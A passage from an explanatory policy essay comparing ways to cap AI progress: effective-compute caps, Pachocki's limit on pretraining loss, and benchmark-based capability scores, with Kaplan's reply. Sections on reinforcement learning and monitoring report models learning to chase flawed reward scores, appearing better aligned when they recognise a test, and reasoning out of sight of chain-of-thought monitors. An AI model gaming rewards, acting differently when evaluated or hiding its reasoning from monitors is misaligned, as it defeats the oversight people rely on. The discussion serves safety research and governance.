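3. Fit the curve to the models' losses to find E, A and a.
4. Measure the new model's loss, L, on the same test text.
5. Invert the curve to find how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach L. Since L − E = A·C^(−a), the answer is C_eff = (A/(L − E))^(1/a).
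6. Compare C_eff with the allowance.

The following numbers are illustrative. A regulator trains three reference models and gets these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.600 |
| 10^22 | 1.231 |
| 10^24 | 0.998 |

The curve through these points has E = 0.6, A = 100 and a = 0.1. A developer then trains a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its loss is 0.900. The reference recipe would have needed

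C_eff = (100/(0.900 − 0.6))^(1/0.1) = 333^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer used 5 × 10^24 operations, but the model's effective compute is 1.7 × 10^25, so the efficiency multiplier is about 3.4. If the allowance is 10^25 in effective compute, the model exceeds it by about 70%, although its raw operation count is only half the allowance.

The reference family need not be expensive. At 2024 chip rental prices, the largest model in this example would have cost about $700,000. A regulator could pay for the family and apply the same curve to every developer. Their figures would then be comparable, unlike the companies' early multiples.

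On the curve, the reference recipe reaches a loss of about 0.916 at 10^25 FLOP, so an allowance of 10^25 FLOP would permit any model with a loss of about 0.916 or more. An effective-compute cap based on loss is therefore a minimum permitted loss expressed in FLOP, as long as the reference recipe and the test text stay the same. OpenAI's proposal uses the loss directly. Converting the loss to FLOP makes the limit easier to interpret and to compare with growth in hardware, but a small error in the loss becomes a large error in FLOP.

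A regulator could follow the same steps with a benchmark score in place of loss, if the reference models' scores rose predictably with compute.

### How much training an allowance would permit

A growth cap on effective compute would usually require developers to reduce their physical compute. For example, if physical training compute doubles and efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. If a cap let effective compute only double each year, it would grow eightfold in three years. Because efficiency would still be tripling, physical compute would have to shrink by a third each year.

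The table compares this with no cap and with a raw cap that freezes physical compute at its starting level. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Year | Effective compute, no cap | Effective compute, physical compute frozen | Effective compute, 2x cap | Physical compute allowed under the 2x cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |
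| 3 | 216 | 27 | 8 | 0.30 |

Even if the size of training runs were frozen, effective compute after three years would be more than three times what the 2x cap would allow. Under the cap, developers would need nearly eight years to reach 216 times the starting level, which they would otherwise reach in three.

If the cap allows effective compute to grow by a factor of g each year and efficiency grows by a factor of e, physical compute can grow by a factor of at most g/e. This limit doesn't depend on how fast physical compute grew before. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, where compute triples instead of doubling, developers under a 2x cap would still have to cut physical compute by a third each year.

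The effect of a cap depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If AI-assisted research pushed progress to Anthropic's figure of 81x a year while physical compute still tripled, efficiency would be growing 27-fold. A cap that let effective compute double each year would then require developers to cut the physical compute in their largest runs by about 93% annually. An effective-compute cap would be most valuable in these conditions, because a raw limit would permit enormous gains in capability. It would also be hardest to enforce, because the permitted runs would soon be small enough to hide.

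A regulator would also have to decide whether to measure growth from each developer's own starting level or set a common ceiling. If each developer could at most double its own effective compute each year, those who were behind would stay behind, a problem much like the complaint about second-class status under Nardo's target. A common ceiling would let them catch up with the leader as fast as they liked. Competition at the frontier would probably become closer, but no developer could go beyond the ceiling.

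The cap would leave developers with a lot of spare computing power. If a developer's total stock doubled every year in the first example, after three years it would have eight times as much computing power, while its largest permitted run would be less than a third of the original size. It could use the rest to serve customers or to run experiments that made its methods still more efficient. Those experiments would not entitle it to train a stronger model while the cap was in force, but they would add to an algorithmic overhang, a stock of unused efficiency gains that the developer could apply all at once if the cap lapsed or it decided to cheat.

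## The case for a limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers limit pretraining loss directly. This would avoid converting the loss to FLOP, which requires a frozen recipe, a family of reference models and a fitted curve. In the OpenAI figures he published with the proposal, the loss falls much faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

### Compression and capability

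Pachocki argues that modern AI is simpler than it looks. He thinks the many methods developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the ideal code for something with probability p is about −log₂ p bits long, which is also a model's loss on a token it gave probability p. In the two-token example earlier, Model 1 had a loss of 1.5 bits per token, so it could store the text in 3 bits, while Model 2 would need 2 bits.

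A model has to learn some of the structure behind a proof or a computer program to predict its next line, so better compression plausibly brings more general ability. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team treated pretraining as compression and insisted on loss as a core metric, ahead of benchmarks of particular tasks.

Nobody can work out from this theory which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki relies instead on OpenAI's record, which KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the proposal, sets out:

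| Model | Log-perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

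Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a pretraining loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he thinks it's possible that nobody is testing for them today.

He also argues that loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. A benchmark loses its value once models get nearly everything right, which now happens quickly, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity as a measure for years. In his view, it has reliably signaled new capabilities, though not which ones.

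The table is fairly weak evidence for that last claim, because Pachocki matched the capabilities to the losses afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, responded in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's record supports the general idea that a large drop in loss brings new capabilities, but it gives much less reason to think that 0.70 is a more important level than 0.72.

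### Common limits and milestones

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. The next limit would then apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior.

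Unlike Nardo's curve, this scheme has no timetable. Developers could cross several limits in a year if safety research went well, but would have to wait if it stalled.

Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from progress in mathematics. KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. According to overfeed.news, he thinks AI research could go the same way, with an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and work on alignment and monitoring could hardly keep up.

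A raw compute cap would do little against an avalanche of that kind, because the advances would be in methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right metric, but called it "directionally much better than just compute", because gains in compute efficiency seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

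Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. However, loss alone reveals less than effective compute published next to raw FLOP, the disclosure that worried Heim and Koessler. A competitor who sees a loss of 0.76 without the FLOP behind it can't tell whether OpenAI reached it with clever methods or a huge training run.

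### Effective compute without the conversion

A loss limit counts the same things as an effective-compute cap based on loss. Take the reference curve from the earlier example, L = 0.6 + 100·C^(−0.1). With 10^25 FLOP, the reference recipe reaches a loss of 0.916. There are several ways for a developer to get down to 0.895:

- It can double the compute to 2 × 10^25 FLOP and leave the recipe alone.
- It can keep the compute at 10^25 FLOP and improve the architecture until the constant in the curve falls from 100 to 93.3.
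- It can keep both the compute and the architecture, and choose better training data that has the same effect on the constant.

All three models have an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a loss limit of 0.90 would block all of them. The regulator would only need to measure the loss on a suitable text, without knowing which route the developer had taken or how many FLOP it had used.

Limiting loss directly, without converting it to FLOP, also removes a source of error. The conversion requires a regulator to estimate E, the irreducible loss, and small mistakes in E have large effects. With a loss limit of 0.90, models that score 0.89 and 0.91 on the same text are on different sides of the limit whatever E is.

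With a limit on loss, the regulator loses a natural way to set a schedule. A rule letting effective compute double each year would be equivalent to letting the gap between the loss and E shrink by about 7% a year on this curve, so the regulator would again have to estimate E. Pachocki avoids this problem by tying his limits to milestones, but somebody would still have to decide how far apart to place them.

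### The acceleration in 2026

The 13 models in OpenAI's series improved faster after February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, one on each side of a break in that month. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Techkoll's Swedish summary of its work. Such a wide range is unsurprising with so few models.

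The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the window where Pachocki expects new capabilities, in less than five months at the faster rate and in nearly three years at the slower one. A limit at 0.70 could therefore start to restrain OpenAI almost at once, or not until close to the end of the decade. Which is more likely depends partly on why the loss began to fall faster.

#### AI-assisted research

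One possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. Models that write code and run experiments would help researchers find better methods, and the next model would help them more. This is the most worrying explanation, because each improvement could speed up the next. It would mean that the avalanche Pachocki fears for 2027 had already begun on a small scale. Mowshowitz doesn't settle on a cause but takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

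#### Two years of work arriving at once

A forum user, gw (2026), offers a more mundane account in *gw's Shortform* and thinks public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its pretraining runs had been using, so it could follow Spud with a series of larger runs. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, long enough for a major training run of three or four months.

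gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The flat stretch before the break fits the story well. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If OpenAI was saving up improvements during that time, the average over the whole period is a better guide to its underlying pace than either line. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years. That is roughly 0.04 a year, or twice the slower rate and about a quarter of the faster one.

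#### A measurement artefact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected its graph for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to divide a text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token contains more text and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. If, for illustration, the same code came to 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would cancel out about two years of progress at the slower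 rate.

An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore make the trend from 2023 to 2025 look flatter than it was and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again at the start of 2026, it can't explain the break, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

Ord also objects that the test text is code. Recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide some evidence against this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 such systems on mixtures of code, web text and miscellaneous data, after correcting for tokenizers. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to his estimate of how capability relates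 to loss. However, none of the models were OpenAI's, and Ivanov was not testing for a break in the trend.

#### Weighing the explanations

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki, offers a partial check. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different datasets, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But a similar change at a second company makes a pure artefact less likely, and its smaller size suggests that much of OpenAI's jump was specific to OpenAI. Both points favor gw's account, at least for part of the acceleration.

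Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, nor METR's own equivalent has a matching break in early 2026, though one might expect scores to jump if the models had suddenly become much more intelligent. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long written reasoning. Improvements in that ability could have kept scores rising while OpenAI's loss was flat, and pretraining could then have taken over as the main source of progress. METR presents this as a hypothesis and gives such notes less review than its reports.

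More data could separate the explanations:

- The training compute of each model would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. If nearly all of it did, there would be little left for faster research to explain.
- The dates on which OpenAI's researchers found each improvement would distinguish a backlog from a burst of new ideas. On gw's account, many of the methods in Spud would date from 2024 and 2025.
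- Scores for the same 13 models on several kinds of text, in bits per character instead of per token, would expose most artefacts. It would also help to know who wrote the code in OpenAI's test set, since a model may find code by its own predecessors unusually easy to predict.
- Later models will provide evidence too. A backlog runs out, so the decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas research that AI is speeding up should keep the loss falling quickly or make it fall faster still.

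OpenAI could supply the first three now. A group of developers setting a common limit would have good reason to ask for them, because the right spacing between limits depends on how quickly a developer can move from one to the next.

### Pachocki's four difficulties

Pachocki names four problems with his own proposal, and most of the later criticism builds on them. One example is *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

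Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable. OpenAI's figures are for its own codebase, so an Anthropic model with a loss of 0.80 on Anthropic's data could be better or worse than an OpenAI model at 0.80. Mowshowitz thinks this is tolerable at first, because what matters most is how each company's loss changes over time. That works for tracking progress, but applying the same limit to every company requires measuring loss on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily.

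Loss also isn't tied to anything a developer or regulator could act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to a known ability to design pathogens or break into networks, so there is no obvious reason to stop there. Larsen and colleagues see this mainly as a problem of deciding when to slow down, and it doesn't trouble them much because they believe developers should slow down immediately.

The most serious difficulty is that a limit on pretraining loss doesn't restrict progress made after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go meaningfully below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved up to GPT-5.2, including its reasoning models. Ivanov estimates how much progress a limit would miss by comparing models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best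 open-weight models overall, so about 52% of progress would continue under a limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially once a limit gives developers a reason to put all their effort into post-training.

Halving the pace would still be a considerable achievement for a single rule. But Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could most likely build even smarter ones despite the cap.

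The last difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Close to the floor, small improvements in loss represent large advances. The scaling law shows how large. With an exponent of 0.1, going from 0.76 to 0.70 is equivalent to about 6 times as much compute if the floor is 0.40:

((0.76 − 0.40)/(0.70 − 0.40))^(1/0.1) = 1.2^10 ≈ 6

If the floor is 0.60, the gap shrinks from 0.16 to 0.10, so the same step is equivalent to about 110 times as much compute (1.6^10 ≈ 110). Developers who agreed on limits 0.06 apart would not know whether each step was a modest upgrade or several generations of progress. Larsen and colleagues again consider this a question of timing, not a reason to reject the proposal. The problem is bigger for Pachocki's version than for theirs, because he envisages a sequence of limits and they analyze a single one.

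### Lower loss and wrong answers

A limit on loss also assumes that the model with the lower loss is the better one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption can be false.

Their first result concerns a copying task. A transformer reads a string of zeros and ones and has to reproduce it exactly, always outputting the more probable bit. Suppose that it correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string, and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any ε > 0 and any sufficiently large N, there is another string of N bits that the model copies wrongly, although the model's log-perplexity on it is less than

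−log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is completely certain about the original string, γ is zero, and the model's log-perplexity on the strings it gets wrong approaches zero as those strings get longer.

The reason is that, in the common transformer designs the proof covers, a small change to a very long input barely affects the output. Asked to copy thousands of zeros followed by a single 1, the model may output only zeros. That one wrong bit has little effect on the average loss. If the model gave the correct last bit a probability of 1/1,024, its error on that bit would be 10 bits, but over 10,000 bits this would add only 0.001 to the average. Veličković and colleagues tried such strings on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the right and wrong cases converged.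 Gemma's results were noisier but followed the same pattern.

Their second result doesn't depend on long strings. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

−a·log(1 − γ) − (1 − a)·log γ

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.72 bits. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident scores 1.01 bits, because log-perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Perplexity therefore rates the second model as worse, although it answers more questions correctly. At 99% confidence, the second model would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's score. If a regulator blocked models with a loss below 0.8 bits, it would block the first model and permit the second.

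These settings are deliberately simple, and they don't show that loss is usually misleading. The ranking is almost certain across a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and today's models. The results matter more for models close to a limit, where a difference in confidence could determine whether a model exceeds it. Veličković and colleagues also followed a small model through training and found that choosing by perplexity tended to pick the wrong version when the test data differed from the training data. This is a reason for care with a shared test text, which will resemble some developers' training data more than others'.

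### A useful but weaker limit

Larsen and colleagues evaluate a simple version of the proposal, in which developers agree not to train models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI. Apart from the gap in post-training, their main worries are that developers could game the measure and would build up an algorithmic overhang while the limit held.

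Larsen and colleagues don't think any of these problems makes the limit harmful. An overhang does net damage only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained from the limit, and developers might lift the limit gradually or not at all. Auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, and developers could then improve the standard. An incomplete limit could do harm by crowding out better measures, but they think a first working standard would more likely make it easier to add others, including limits on post-training.

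They would be much more enthusiastic if the agreement also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms. Their support for the simple version depends on a reasonable third party adjudicating it, and Pachocki doesn't name one. Without an adjudicator, each developer would measure its own loss and decide for itself when it understood its models well enough to cross the next limit.

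## The case for a limit on benchmark-based capability scores

A limit on loss, or on effective compute based on loss, misses the capability that post-training and tools add. Measuring those gains requires testing the finished model, usually with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A cap on capability scores would bar developers from building or using a model that scores above a set level, regardless of how it reached that score.

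Regulators used to have less need for benchmark-based capability scores. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when scale was the main driver of capabilities, regulators could use scaling laws to roughly predict what kind of advance a training run would produce. Reasoning models made those predictions less reliable because much of their ability comes from post-training.

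A single benchmark would work poorly as a cap because it covers only a narrow range of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Proposals for a score limit therefore use an index that combines many benchmarks, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How the index works

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A statistical model gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability, both on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, has this equation:

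score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model far above that difficulty should score close to 100%, and one far below it close to 0%.

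Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it is little use for separating models far above or below it.

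The equation can also link models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that all slopes are 1:

- Model A scores 50% on an easy test.
- Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one.
- Model C scores 88% on the hard test.

Since σ(2) is about 0.88, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A. A real fit finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores for all models and benchmarks at once. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It did not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability it found was not built into the method.

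The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty, or multiplying them all by some factor and dividing the slopes by it, doesn't change the predictions. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its public index draws on 41 benchmarks and uses different anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Judging by those two models, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the public index.

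The estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. If a regulator set a cap of 160, both models would exceed it by the central estimate, but both could plausibly be under it. A rule would have to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would have no capability score until somebody wrote harder tests.

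A single number also hides specialization. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. A cap on general capability could therefore block an all-rounder but permit a specialist that is stronger in the field the regulator is worried about. A regulator worried about biological weapons, for example, would probably want a separate limit on capability in that field. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

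Still, the index is easier to relate to real work than loss is. The researchers compared their scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The two were closely related (R² = 0.85), and the time horizon doubled with each rise of 0.19 units in the score, or between four and five points on the public scale. A regulator could use this relationship to estimate roughly what kind of work a given cap would permit, but would have no comparable guide for a loss of 0.70.

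### Converting points to compute

The index can also serve as the performance measure in an effective-compute cap. To convert capability to compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

C_m = k·log F_m + b

Here F_m is the model's training compute, the logarithm is the natural one, k is the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. For two models trained by the same recipe, b cancels, which leaves

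F₂/F₁ = exp((C₂ − C₁)/k)

The researchers estimated k from three reference model families, each a generation of Meta's LLaMA models trained with a single recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168.

Take GPT-4o, which scores 1.77, and o3 at its high setting, which scores 2.51. The difference is 0.74, so the compute ratio is

exp(0.74/0.168) ≈ 82

By this conversion, a developer who kept to GPT-4o's recipe would have needed about 80 times as much training compute to match o3. But the two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, so a regulator who measured effective compute by loss would rate o3 only slightly higher than GPT-4o.

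The figure of 80 is very rough. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a ratio of about 40, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a ratio of about 480. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The same method also gives an estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress. With training compute held constant, better methods raised capability by about 0.30 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Depending on the LLaMA family, the true figure could be anywhere from no improvement to 50-fold. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which converts to a 26-fold annual rise in effective compute. Dividing 26 by 6 leaves a little over fourfold for growth in physical compute, close to the four- to fivefold that Epoch AI reports for pretraining. That agreement is some reason to trust the central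 estimate.

A cap that allowed effective compute to double each year would let capability rise by 0.12 units a year, or just under three points on the public scale, compared with about 13 points a year on the trend. The interval around Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, so permitted growth would take over two years to cross it. As with loss, a regulator could skip the conversion and write the limit in points, which would avoid the uncertainty in k but not in the scores.

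### Equal loss, unequal scores

The best evidence for measuring finished models comes from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Kaplan used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code and added its own tests. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. GPT-4o scores 127 on AECI and 128.8 on the public index, but Fable 5 scores 169.9 and 162.5.

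The table shows Kaplan's figures, as reported by 机器之心, alongside the scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | *Rosetta Stone* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
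| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for a loss limit to handle, because it has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, while an AECI cap of 140 would have done the reverse.

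Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*). A model with a low loss will be at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be even more capable.

Since most of AECI's benchmarks are Anthropic's own, one might suspect that they flatter Kaplan's argument. The last column makes that unlikely. It comes from a paper published a year earlier by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and it puts all seven models in the same order. (The two indexes share some data, so they aren't fully independent.)

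However, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, and the *Rosetta Stone* score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a version allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking, so some of the gain comes from computation at the time of use. This barely changes the case against a loss limit, which would miss gains from either source.

All seven models also date from 2024 and 2025, when loss was improving slowly and reasoning was new. Loss and score have moved together more closely in Anthropic's 2026 models. Fable 5 has a loss of 0.250 and an AECI score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 has 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November has 0.225 and 186.3. A loss limit would have held back these models, though developers subject to one would presumably have put more effort into post-training.

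### The push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan thinks that this shift in effort could be dangerous. Under a limit on loss alone, a developer would have good reason to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper pretrained model. The developer might even move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

Kaplan worries that reinforcement learning can teach the wrong thing. Pretraining has one simple goal, whereas reinforcement learning uses many environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of them. If the scoring in one is flawed, a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task properly, and more training strengthens the habit. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

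He also published the results of automated audits for misaligned behavior, covering four models that went through post-training in the same batch. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models generalize better from alignment training, but he acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it was better at recognizing a test.

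The audits don't directly test his warning, which is about a weaker pretrained model reaching the same capability as a stronger one through more reinforcement learning. They compare stronger and weaker pretrained models after similar post-training. The pair closest to the case he describes is probably Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. At maximum effort, Sonnet was two points behind Opus on a general index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sonnet has the worse misalignment score, as Kaplan would expect, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

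Allowing more pretraining also carries a risk, because stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this effect as loss falls and has reported somewhat less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with pretraining. On balance he considers it riskier to limit pretraining and leave reinforcement learning free, but Pachocki could reasonably weigh the same facts differently.

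A cap on scores would remove the artificial incentive to favor reinforcement learning, since a point gained that way would use up as much of the allowance as a point gained from pretraining. But developers wouldn't necessarily choose safer methods. They would choose the cheapest way to reach the cap, which could still be a small model with very heavy reinforcement learning, because small models cost less to run.

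### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan doesn't propose replacing loss with a single capability score. He would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things:

- a measure of capability after post-training, such as the ECI;
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans are still involved.

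The last two address dangers that a general index could easily miss. A model with a moderate score might be unusually good at hiding what it does, and a company could speed up its research by running many copies of a model that is under the cap.

Kaplan also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. The most capable models are the most likely to speed up research and are often unreleased, so tests of public products would come too late. Kaplan combines this with an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Evaluators can score a model's capabilities only once it exists, and the wait would give them time to do so before the model could help build its successor.

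Such access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had a high level of access and could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

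A capability score would be easier to publish, because an evaluator could report that a model was above or below a limit without revealing how the company had trained it. But every evaluator would need to use the same tests for this to work across companies. AECI isn't suitable as it stands, because most of its benchmarks belong to one of the companies that the limit would bind.

### Using the index to adjust other limits

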